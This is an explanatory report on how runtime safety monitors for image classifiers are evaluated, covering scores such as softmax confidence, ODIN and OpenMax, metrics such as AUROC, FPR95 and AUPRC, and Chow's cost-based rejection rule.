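# How safety monitors for learned classifiers are measured, and how they change as the classifier trains

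## What a safety monitor decides and what counts as a mistake

A safety monitor runs alongside a trained classifier and accepts or rejects each input. The system acts on the classifier's answer if the monitor accepts the input; otherwise it discards the answer and does something else. Researchers have proposed monitors for driving, drone landing and other tasks where a wrong answer can hurt someone and nobody can test the classifier on every input it will receive. The literature also calls them supervisors, runtime monitors or out-of-distribution detectors.

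Many monitors use the classifier's internal numbers, so their quality depends partly on the classifier, which changes throughout training. Some experiments suggest that a monitor improves as its classifier becomes more accurate and gets worse once the classifier overfits. Whether this holds depends a good deal on what the monitor is meant to reject.

### From confidence to a decision

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. A neural network does this by computing one raw number per class, the logit, and answering with the class whose logit is highest. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ … zₙ into positive numbers that add up to one:

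pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

If a classifier with three classes, dog, cat and truck, produces logits of 8, 7 and 0 for an image, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0002. The formula doesn't guarantee that "dog" has a 73% chance of being right. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Probabilities can be this high because the exponential turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in the probabilities, and because there is no class for "none of these".

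The monitor condenses whatever information it uses into one number, the anomaly score, and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold. If the score is one minus the top probability, the dog image gets 0.27, so the monitor accepts it at a threshold of 0.4 and rejects it at 0.2.

Every decision then falls into one of four cells. The counts here are invented, for a stream of 1,000 images:

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts | Total |
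|---|---|---|---|
| Input to reject (positive) | 170 correct rejections | 30 false acceptances | 200 |
| Input to accept (negative) | 80 false rejections | 720 correct acceptances | 800 |

This monitor rejects 170 of the 200 images it should reject, a true positive rate of 85%, and wrongly rejects 80 of the other 800, a false positive rate of 10%. Raising the threshold can only move images from the rejected column to the accepted column, which means fewer false rejections and more false acceptances.

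In this report, a "positive" is an input the monitor should reject, but usage varies. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) counts ordinary images as positives, so a "false positive" in its tables is an unfamiliar image that the monitor accepted.

A false acceptance passes a bad answer on to the system. A false rejection mostly reduces availability, the system's readiness to do its job, but it can also reduce safety, as Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. For example, a car that brakes hard on a motorway because of a false alarm endangers the traffic behind it.

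What happens after a rejection therefore matters a great deal. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019), written by a Swedish group from universities and the car industry, proposes that the software switch to a "safe track", a simpler function without machine learning that engineers can certify by conventional means. In medical diagnosis, the natural fallback is a doctor. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) leaves the choice to the system's designer and suggests asking a person for a label, consulting another sensor, or blurring the image slightly and trying again.

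### Outliers, mistakes and harm

The rows of the table depend on a decision about which inputs the monitor should reject. Three criteria are in use, and they do not select the same inputs.

Safety monitors are most often meant to detect outliers, which are inputs unlike the data the classifier trained on. An outlier may be an image of an object from a class the classifier does not know, a familiar object under strange conditions such as fog or a failing sensor, or an image that an attacker has altered. Other monitors are meant to detect the classifier's own mistakes, on any input. A third kind should stop answers that would lead the system into danger.

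Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a network can classify an outlier correctly and misclassify an inlier. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and brightened the test images step by step. The network's accuracy fell from 94% to 38% at the strongest setting, where most people would call the washed-out images outliers. Yet the network still labelled one of the cats correctly. A monitor that rejects this image correctly detects an outlier but discards a correct answer. The same network misclassified an unaltered test photograph of a frog, which is clearly an inlier, so a perfect outlier detector would let the wrong answer through.

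Guerin and colleagues argue that not all errors are equally hazardous, using the example of a car's detector that misses a pedestrian on the pavement. The same miss would be more hazardous if the pedestrian were in the road. Harm depends on where the car is going and what it does next, so it cannot be measured from the camera image and its correct label alone. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, therefore recommends judging a monitor inside the system it serves.

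Guérin and colleagues argue that monitors should target mistakes, and that outliers are only a stand-in for them. One reason they give is that outliers have no clear boundary. At a milder brightness setting, for example, the network still got 80% of the images right, so it is unclear whether those images count as outliers. They also cite a finding that in high-dimensional data, such as images, even ordinary test examples almost never lie between the training examples. Strictly speaking, then, only the training data are certain to be inliers. Mistakes avoid this problem because one can identify them by comparing the network's answer with the label.

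This argument is strong for brightness, blur and fog. It is weaker for objects of an unknown class, because the classifier has no right answer available and every outlier is also a mistake. The two targets then differ only on the inliers that the classifier gets wrong. In practice, though, some outliers can belong to a class the classifier knows. Henriksson and colleagues test a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, and count every answer on an outlier as wrong, though they note that some animals and vehicles occur in both collections. Their rule therefore counts it as an error when the classifier calls a Tiny ImageNet cat a cat.

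The set of outliers is the same for every classifier, but the set of mistakes depends on the classifier's weights. Guérin and colleagues define a classifier's "scope" as the inputs on which it is correct, D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f is the classifier and Ω the true labelling, and observe that a network with different weights will probably have a different scope. If a monitor is meant to catch mistakes, further training therefore changes both the monitor's scores and the inputs it should catch. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that the training set often contains examples that the classifier gets wrong, so it is not a safe reference for good inputs.

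Recent work on vision-based aircraft landing keeps the distinction, but the terms vary. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" for inputs on which the model cannot be relied on to perform acceptably, which is close to Guérin's sense. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses nearly the same phrase for inputs that fail to activate the internal features that the model's answer normally depends on. The model might still answer correctly on such an input by luck.

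### Three scores computed from the classifier

**Maximum softmax probability** gives the anomaly score used in the dog example, one minus the highest class probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for detecting both mistakes and outliers, after finding that correctly classified inputs tend to get a higher top probability than either. The probability itself may mislead, as the 91% for noise shows, but the score can still be useful if it ranks inputs mostly in the right order. It requires no extra training, and its only setting is the threshold. But any input that drives one logit far above the others gets a low anomaly score, however little it resembles the training data. Bendale and Boult discuss "fooling" images, meaningless to a human eye, that attackers or researchers construct to do this.

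**ODIN.** Liang and colleagues keep the softmax score and change two things before reading it. They first divide all logits by a large number T, the temperature:

S(x; T) = maxₖ exp(zₖ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T))

The earlier dog image has logits 8, 7 and 0, and an unfamiliar image might have logits 3, 1.3 and 1.3. At the ordinary temperature of 1, both have a top probability of 0.73, so the baseline cannot distinguish them. At T = 1,000, the dog scores 0.3343 and the unfamiliar image 0.3337. The difference is small, but a threshold can separate the two images. At high temperature, the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the rest, which is 4.5 for the dog and 1.7 for the other image. Liang and colleagues found that inliers generally have larger gaps. Dogs look like cats and nothing like trucks, so a real dog image produces some logits close to the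 top one and others far below it.

The other change is to the image itself. ODIN computes how the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel and shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score. To a first approximation,

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · ‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁

where x̃ is the shifted image and the last factor adds up the sensitivities of all pixels. Inliers tend to have the larger sensitivities, so the same nudge lifts their scores further and widens the distance to the outliers. One minus the resulting score serves as the anomaly score.

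The drawback of this method is that T and ε must be tuned. Liang and colleagues chose them using 1,000 held-out images from each outlier collection on which they then tested. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) objects that this yields a separate ε for every kind of outlier, and proposes a way to search for ε without using outliers. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning outliers seems to matter little, but the outliers a monitor will encounter in the field aren't known in advance.

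**OpenMax.** Bendale and Boult look at the whole pattern of logits. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the logits for other sharks and for whales, and leaves baseball alone. A fooling image may push up "hammerhead" without its usual companions. OpenMax measures how far a pattern departs from the typical one:

1. After training, collect the training images that the classifier gets right and average their logits class by class. Each class now has a mean vector.
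2. Measure how far each of these images lies from its class mean, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances (the 20 largest, in Bendale and Boult's main experiments). The fitted curve converts any distance into a probability that the input does not belong to the class.
3. For a new input, take the highest-ranking classes, ten in those experiments, and lower their logits according to these probabilities, with most weight on the top class.
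4. Add up what this removes and make it the logit of an extra class, "unknown". Apply softmax to the enlarged list.
5. Reject the input if "unknown" wins, or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

OpenMax can still fail to reject an unknown species of shark, because its pattern lies close to that of a known one. This is why the last step has a second condition. OpenMax is designed to give a decision rather than a graded score. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) had to convert its output into an anomaly score by subtracting the largest class probability from one, and they attribute some of its weaker results to this use.

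### A monitor that receives only the input

All three scores change whenever the classifier's weights change, and OpenMax's means and curves must be refitted. A variational autoencoder's score is unaffected because the autoencoder is a separate network, which learns to compress images into a short code and rebuild them. It gives a lower bound on the log-probability of an image under the patterns it has learned, and the negative of that bound is the anomaly score. Henriksson and colleagues trained one on simulated images of a sunny motorway, and it separated these without error from outlier images of fog and city streets.

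Such a monitor has no access to the classifier's output. If its target is outliers, it performs the same at every stage of the classifier's training, so the claim that monitors improve along with their classifiers cannot apply to it. If its target is mistakes, its measured performance may still change because the classifier gets different images wrong as it learns, but its scores use no information about those errors.

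### The vocabulary of training

Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad its answers are on labelled examples. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. Engineers usually lower it on a schedule, so that steps are large early on, when accuracy jumps about from one epoch to the next, and smaller later, when the network settles. Henriksson and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, divided the rate by ten after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150, and saved a checkpoint every ten epochs.

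Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, either on the training data or on a test set that the network has not trained on. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. If the image with logits 8, 7 and 0 shows a dog, its loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If it shows a truck, the loss is 8.3. Training can raise the dog's probability from 0.73 to 0.99 and lower the loss to 0.01 without changing the accuracy. The anomaly score for that image also drops, from 0.27 to 0.01, so a monitor's scores can differ considerably between two checkpoints with equal accuracy.

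A model overfits when it keeps improving on the training data without improving as much on new data. When overfitting appears to start depends on which measure is used. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021) found that the training and test losses began to diverge after only ten epochs, but results on the test set kept improving long afterwards, except in the runs where they varied the learning rate.

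## ROC curves and the numbers read from them

The monitor in the earlier table had a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 10% at one threshold. Other thresholds give different pairs of rates. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the pairs for every threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis.

### Drawing the curve from ten scores

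The table lists ten invented images, five outliers and five inliers, sorted by anomaly score. Each row gives the two rates when the threshold is just below that row's score, so the monitor rejects that image and every image above it.

| Anomaly score | Image | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | outlier | 20% | 0% |
| 0.91 | outlier | 40% | 0% |
| 0.83 | outlier | 60% | 0% |
| 0.74 | inlier | 60% | 20% |
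| 0.62 | outlier | 80% | 20% |
| 0.51 | inlier | 80% | 40% |
| 0.38 | inlier | 80% | 60% |
| 0.27 | inlier | 80% | 80% |
| 0.15 | outlier | 100% | 80% |
| 0.04 | inlier | 100% | 100% |

The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is above every score and the monitor rejects nothing. As the threshold drops, the curve moves up by a fifth for each outlier rejected and right by a fifth for each inlier rejected. It ends in the top right corner, where the monitor rejects everything. A perfect monitor's curve runs straight up the left edge and then along the top.

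Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, describe this procedure and note that thresholds are needed only where the sorted list switches from one kind of example to the other. The monitor can also reach any point on a straight line between two points of the curve by choosing at random, with suitable probabilities, which of the two thresholds to apply to each input.

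### What the area measures

The area under the curve, AUROC, consists of vertical strips. Each inlier in the table adds a strip one fifth wide, and its height is the share of outliers that score above that inlier. The heights are 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1, so the area is their average, 0.80. Counting pairs gives the same number: there are 25 ways to pick one outlier and one inlier, and the outlier has the higher score in 20 of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, gives the general formula:

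AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ · P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen positive and S⁻ is the score of a randomly chosen negative. Ties count half because lowering the threshold past a tied pair moves the curve up and right at once, along the diagonal of a rectangle, so half of the rectangle's area lies under the curve. If the positives are the classifier's mistakes instead of outliers, the same construction gives the failure AUROC.

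A monitor that scores images at random has an AUROC of about 0.5, but so can a monitor whose scores are informative. If half of the outliers scored above every inlier and the other half below every inlier, the AUROC would be 0.5, although two thresholds would separate the groups perfectly.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the monitor tends to rank inputs the wrong way round. In 2022, Henriksson and colleagues fed random noise to VGG16, a standard image network, which had been trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 33% with the softmax baseline, 6% with OpenMax and 5.5% with ODIN. They explain that the noise stimulated the network more strongly than the training images did, so it looked like the more familiar input. Reversing ODIN's score would turn 5.5% into 94.5%, but it would also turn the same monitor's 86% on Tiny ImageNet into 14%. Someone who doesn't know which outliers to expect therefore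 cannot repair the monitor this way.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them does not change it. It also stays the same if outliers become rarer but their scores keep the same distribution. It requires no choice of threshold, which *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) gives as a reason to trust it. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, reviewed how researchers evaluate outlier detectors and found no work that omitted AUROC. They object that it ignores how far apart the scores of inliers and outliers are, and that a deployed monitor needs a single threshold for all kinds of outliers.

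### Metrics at a single threshold

Four common metrics each measure a monitor's performance at one point on the curve. The last column of the table below is for the softmax monitor that Henriksson and colleagues evaluated in 2019, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images as inliers and 10,000 Tiny ImageNet images as outliers. Its AUROC was 0.857.

| Metric | Where it puts the threshold | What it reports | Ten images | CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet |
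|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 95% of outliers rejected | share of inliers rejected | 80% | about 57% |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 5% of inliers rejected | share of outliers rejected | 60% | 28.4% |
| Precision at 95% recall | 95% of outliers rejected | share of rejections that are correct | 56% | 62.3% |
| False negative rate at 95% FPR | 95% of inliers rejected | share of outliers accepted | 0% | 0.22% |

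The 57% is calculated from the 2019 paper's precision figure, which is possible because the two groups are the same size. The paper does not report it directly. With only five images of each kind, no threshold gives exactly 5% or 95%, so the fourth column uses the nearest threshold that is at least as strict as the metric requires.

FPR95 can depend on a few outliers that are hard to detect. In the ten-image example, the monitor can catch four of the five outliers while rejecting one inlier. Catching the fifth, which has a score of 0.15, requires rejecting three more inliers and raises the false positive rate from 20% to 80%. An FPR95 of 57% is better than chance, which gives about 95%, but few people would run a monitor that rejects more than half of the good inputs. Whether 10% would be acceptable depends on what the system does after a rejection. The precision metric uses the same threshold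 as FPR95, so the same concerns apply to it.

A false positive rate of 5% is closer to practice, and *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports the true positive rate at that level as performance under a controlled level of false alarms. Even 5% may be too high, since a camera that takes ten pictures a second would produce a false rejection every two seconds on average. At a 5% false positive rate, the softmax monitor misses more than 70% of the outliers, despite an AUROC of 0.857.

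Henriksson and colleagues include the point where the monitor rejects 95% of the inliers as a test for overconfidence, though nobody would choose to reject that many in practice. An outlier that the monitor still accepts at that point has a score as low as those of the most ordinary 5% of inliers. The 0.22% is 22 of the 10,000 outliers.

The metrics also differ in what an engineer must know to set the threshold. An engineer needs only inlier scores to find the threshold that rejects 5% of inliers. FPR95 uses a threshold calculated from the outliers in the test, so each outlier collection has its own. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues applied a single threshold to ODIN, one that rejected 5% of CIFAR-10 images, and tested it on several collections. ODIN missed 4% of the Tiny ImageNet images but 51% of the images in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. A threshold chosen for SVHN would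 have reduced the misses to 18.5%, but it would also have rejected 18.5% of the inliers. Engineers can't choose a threshold this way for a monitor in the field, because they don't know which kind of outlier it will encounter.

### When papers count inliers as positives

Many papers follow Liang and colleagues in counting inliers as the positives. The monitor then usually outputs a normality score, which is high for familiar inputs. Swapping the positive and negative classes and reversing the score leaves AUROC unchanged, because each correctly ordered pair of an inlier and an outlier stays correctly ordered. Doing only one of the two turns an AUROC of 0.80 into 0.20.

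FPR95 depends on which class is called positive. If inliers are the positives, a true positive rate of 95% means that the monitor accepts 95% of the inliers, and the false positive rate is the share of outliers it accepts. With outliers as the positives, as in this report, that share is one minus the TPR at 5% FPR. For the softmax monitor, "FPR95" is about 57% under one convention and 71.6% under the other. For the ten images, it is 80% and 40%, respectively. Either convention can give the higher value, so no rule of thumb converts one into the other.

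Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions for FPR95 in the literature, along with papers that do not state which they use. Recent papers still differ. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, defines FPR95 as the share of normal inputs that the monitor flags, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines it as the chance that an outlier passes as normal. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, states that outliers are the positive class but sets the threshold where 95% of inliers are correctly classified. *GOLD* (2025) gives both definitions in one paragraph. Readers comparing two published FPR95 values should check which group the 95% refers to in each.

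### Two monitors with the same area

Two ROC curves can cross and still have the same area under them. Suppose that monitors A and B both have an area of 0.80. Monitor A scores 60% of the outliers above every inlier and separates the rest from inliers no better than chance. Its curve starts on the left edge at a true positive rate of 60% and rises in a straight line to the top right corner. Monitor B scores 60% of the inliers below every outlier and separates the other inliers from outliers no better than chance. Its curve rises in a straight line from the bottom left corner to the top edge, which it reaches at a false positive rate of 40%, and then runs along the top.

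| False positive rate | TPR of monitor A | TPR of monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 5% | 62% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 68% | 50% |
| 28.6% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| 40% | 76% | 100% |
| 60% | 84% | 100% |

A is the better monitor if the system can tolerate a false rejection rate of up to 28.6%, and B is better if it can tolerate more. A car that brakes on every rejection would need A. A laboratory where a doctor rechecks every rejected scan might prefer B, which misses nothing if it is allowed to reject 40% of the good scans. The single-threshold metrics also rank the two monitors differently. FPR95, where lower is better, favours B (38% against 87.5%), while the TPR at 5% FPR favours A (62% against 12.5%).

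A system can combine monitors A and B by tossing a fair coin for each input. If it applies A's strictest useful threshold on heads and B's 40% threshold on tails, it rejects 80% of outliers and 20% of inliers. Neither monitor alone rejects as many outliers at that false positive rate.

The ROC curves of real monitors do cross in this way. In the 2022 comparison by Henriksson and colleagues, with Tiny ImageNet as outliers, ODIN had a higher AUROC than the softmax baseline on all four networks but a worse FPR95 on three of them. On VGG16, for example, ODIN's AUROC was 86.5% against the baseline's 84.9%, and its FPR95 was 61.0% against 59.7%. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a similar reversal for a CIFAR-10 classifier with handwritten digits as outliers. ODIN has a higher AUROC than the ViM detector (95.3% against 94.8%) but a worse FPR95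 (23.8% against 18.4%).

### Perfect scores for fog and for city streets

Even a perfect ROC curve doesn't show how far the anomaly scores of outliers lie from those of normal inputs. Henriksson and colleagues tested their motorway autoencoder on 787 pictures of the motorway in fog and, separately, on 488 pictures of city streets. Both tests gave an AUROC of 1, a TPR of 100% at 5% FPR and a precision of 100% at 95% recall. But when they plotted the distributions of the anomaly scores, the city scores lay closer to the motorway scores than the fog scores did. They concluded that city streets were the harder outliers for this monitor.

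One number in their results table does differ between the two tests. The share of inputs that the monitor can still accept after excluding every outlier is 0.50 for fog and 0.62 for the city. This difference only reflects how many outliers each test contained, because inliers made up 788 of the 1,575 fog images (0.50) and 788 of the 1,276 city images (0.62). It doesn't show that the city test was easier.

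An AUROC of 1 means that at least one threshold separates the test images without error. It does not give the width of the gap in which such thresholds lie. If the gap is narrow, a slightly unusual motorway picture or a slightly quieter street could end up on the wrong side. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a metric for this, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). For scores between 0 and 1, they plot the false positive rate and the false negative rate against the threshold and average the areas under the two curves. This works out as

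AUTC = ½ · (mean inlier score + 1 − mean outlier score)

so 0 is ideal and 0.5 is what a random monitor gets. For the ten images it is about 0.35.

Unlike AUROC, AUTC changes if someone rescales the scores, even though every decision could stay the same. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. At high temperature, ODIN gave the dog and the unfamiliar image in the earlier example scores of 0.3343 and 0.3337. Raw scores this close together produce an AUTC of almost exactly 0.5, however well they rank the inputs. AUTC also weights both kinds of error equally. Plots of the two score distributions, such as those for fog and city, show how well the scores separate without reducing the separation to a number that depends on their scale.

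### Precision when outliers are rare

In most of these tests, about half of the images are outliers. In use, outliers may be rare, and then most rejections can be wrong even if both error rates are low. Suppose that a monitor has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, and that one input in 1,000 is an outlier. Among 100,000 inputs, the monitor rejects 95 of the 100 outliers and 4,995 of the 99,900 inliers. Only 95 of its 5,090 rejections, or about 1.9%, are correct.

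The share of rejections that are correct is the precision. With π for the base rate, the share of positives among all inputs,

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

For half of the rejections to be correct in this example, the FPR would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. The softmax monitor's precision of 62.3% also depends on the proportion of outliers in its test, which was half of the images. With one outlier in 1,000 images, the same monitor at the same threshold would have a precision of about 0.17%.

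Low precision is not always a problem. The monitor in the example rejects only 5.1% of all inputs, and the system can handle that many rejections if the fallback uses few resources. Precision matters more if a person has to examine each rejection and finds nothing wrong 98 times out of 100.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for the TPR. For the ten images, precision is 100% until the monitor has caught three outliers, 80% when it has caught four and 56% when it has caught all five. Averaged over the five outliers, precision is 0.87. This average precision is one common way to compute the area under the curve, AUPRC. If there were ten inliers at each inlier score instead of one, the ROC curve and its area of 0.80 would stay the same, but the average precision would fall to 0.68. A random ranking gets an AUPRC near the base rate rather than 0.5.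 *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* therefore reports average precision separately for each proportion of outliers.

Joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines is wrong, because precision does not change evenly as the threshold moves. Davis and Goadrich give an extreme example with 433 positives, 56,164 negatives and only one known intermediate point. Straight lines give an area of 0.50, whereas the correct area is 0.031.

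### Whether AUPRC is better than AUROC for rare positives

Many papers on outlier detection state that AUROC is too optimistic when outliers are rare and that AUPRC is more suitable. *GOLD* and *What Information Matters?* (2026) both make this claim, and the latter also describes FPR95 as independent of the threshold. Papers usually cite Davis and Goadrich for the AUROC claim, but their argument is narrower.

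"The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves" recommends precision-recall curves for data with few positives. If negatives are very numerous, thousands of extra false rejections barely change the FPR, so two ROC curves can look alike while the precision differs greatly. The paper proves that one monitor's ROC curve is at or above another's everywhere if and only if the same holds for their precision-recall curves. The monitor with the higher AUROC can therefore have the lower AUPRC only when the curves cross. The paper gives an example of such a crossing with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, in which one ranking has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, and the other has 0.875 and 0.038. The first ranking has the higher AUPRC because it places just over half of the positives near the very top, where most of the area under a precision-recall curve comes from.

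McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim. They show that the two areas differ in how they weight false rejections. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive, E the average over all positives, and R(t) the share of all inputs that score above t. Then

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(t) / R(t)]

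R(t) is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it makes false rejections there count for more. Among the ten images, two inliers each rank directly above an outlier, with scores of 0.74 and 0.62 in the upper pair and 0.27 and 0.15 in the lower pair. Correcting the order of either pair raises AUROC from 0.80 to 0.84. Correcting the upper pair raises average precision from 0.87 to 0.91, but correcting the lower pair raises it only to 0.885. FPR95 changes only when the lower pair is corrected, falling from 80% to 60%.

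McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on how serious each kind of error is, not on how rare the positives are. They recommend AUROC when missing a positive is the worse error, because such a system uses a low threshold and mistakes among low scores matter most. They recommend AUPRC for finding a few promising candidates, such as molecules for a costly drug trial. They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups with a higher proportion of positives. They simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%, and repeatedly chose the change that raised AUPRC most. In one version, the AUROC of the 1% group fell. For a monitor, such groups might be weather conditions or regions.

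They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cite no source for the claim. Davis and Goadrich are cited for it 144 times, although they never claimed that the *area* under the precision-recall curve should be preferred.

McDermott and colleagues are right about the mathematics, but rarity still matters indirectly. If one input in 1,000 is an outlier and each false rejection does some harm, the designer may need a high threshold because there are so many inliers. The top of the ranking then matters most, and AUPRC may describe it better than AUROC. A designer who knows the base rate and the tolerable number of false rejections can avoid the dispute by comparing the monitors' TPR at that limit.

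### Recent criticism from outlier detection

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 object to relying on the standard pair of AUROC and FPR95. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on welding, notes that FPR95 depends on one arbitrary threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, objects to AUROC because a deployed detector runs at a single threshold, and some detectors with a useful AUROC for certain anomalies perform poorly at the 95% point. It therefore lists the detector with the best AUROC next to the one with the best FPR95. However, it still sets the threshold using the test anomalies' scores, which an operator would not have.

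*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) deals with object detectors, which must find objects in an image before classifying them. If the detector draws no box around an unknown object, there is no score to rank, so the miss does not affect AUROC or FPR95. Both numbers can therefore be good even when a vehicle is driving towards an object its detector missed. The paper recommends adding metrics that count the unknown objects a detector ignores.

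Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, question whether a high outlier AUROC is evidence that a monitor can detect a classifier's errors. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score for detecting outliers has a higher TPR at any FPR than the ratio p_out(x) / p_in(x), which compares how probable the input x is among outliers and among inliers. This ratio does not depend on the classifier, so a monitor could have the best attainable outlier AUROC and no information about which inliers the classifier gets wrong. Paplhám and colleagues also compared fourteen methods on images that many people had labelled. Some methods that ranked near the top on one task, such as outlier detection, ranked near the bottom on another, such as finding the inputs where a better classifier would make fewer errors.

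## Rejection rates, coverage and the accuracy of what is accepted

ROC curves show how well a monitor ranks inputs, but using the monitor also requires choosing how many inputs to reject. Rejecting more inputs leaves fewer wrong answers, but also fewer answers altogether. The best rejection rate depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a rejection.

### When a rejection is worth its cost

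Chow (1957) treated this question for machines that read characters. He gave a weight to each outcome: an error, a rejection and a correct answer. Call these costs w_e, w_r and w_c, and let p be the probability that the classifier's answer is right. Answering then costs p·w_c + (1 − p)·w_e on average, and rejecting costs w_r. Rejecting is cheaper when

1 − p > (w_r − w_c) / (w_e − w_c)

Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs 20 times as much as a doctor's recheck and a correct diagnosis costs nothing. Under Chow's rule, the system should then reject every scan with more than a 5% chance of a wrong answer. If each correct automatic diagnosis instead saves as much as a recheck costs, then w_c, the cost of a correct diagnosis measured in rechecks, is −1. The threshold rises to 2/21, or about 9.5%, and the system should accept slightly more scans.

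*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the most common form of the rule, in which an error has a loss of 1, a correct answer 0 and a rejection c. The system rejects an input if its highest class probability is at most 1 − c. The softmax monitor applies the same rule to the softmax output instead of the true probability, so its threshold corresponds to a value of c.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* lets the rejection cost c vary with the input. This suits a car that makes an emergency stop when it rejects an input, because stopping is more dangerous on a motorway than in a car park. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule for any measure of loss: reject if the expected loss from answering is at least c. A designer can therefore assign a higher loss to mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow than to mistaking a shadow for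 a pedestrian.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that nobody knows them exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An error in a probability matters only if it changes the decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with c = 0.2 and two classes, the decision is the same whether the top probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above the threshold of 0.8.

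The benefit of rejecting more inputs shrinks as the threshold falls. Suppose a classifier has a 40% chance of error on one tenth of its inputs and a 2% chance on the rest, so it gets 5.8% of all inputs wrong. Rejecting the difficult tenth reduces silent failures to 1.8% of all inputs. Rejecting another tenth removes only 0.2 percentage points more. In general, the inputs at the margin have an error probability equal to the threshold, so each further rejection prevents that many errors on average. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) derives this from Chow's 1970 result that the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the threshold.

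Chow's second paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), also notes that one can calculate the error rate directly from the rejection rates. If R(s) is the rejection rate at threshold s, the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong at threshold t is

∫₀ᵗ R(s) ds − t · R(t)

In the example, R is 1 for thresholds below 0.02 and 0.1 for thresholds between 0.02 and 0.4. At t = 0.1 the formula gives 0.028 − 0.01 = 0.018, which is the 1.8% above. The calculation uses no labels, so an operator could in principle compute the error rate from unlabelled inputs. But this works only if the network's probabilities are correct, and those of a network that gives random noise a top probability of 91% are not. Operators therefore need labelled test data to measure the error rate at a given rejection rate.

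### What a rejection rate buys

Coverage is the share of inputs that the monitor accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs:

selective risk = wrong answers accepted / answers accepted

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong and its monitor rejects 200. If the monitor rejects at random, about 80 of the 800 accepted answers are wrong, and the selective risk stays at 10%. If it rejects all the mistakes, the selective risk is zero. If it rejects only correct answers, the risk rises to 12.5%. The rejection rate is 20% in all three cases, so it doesn't mean much without the selective risk.

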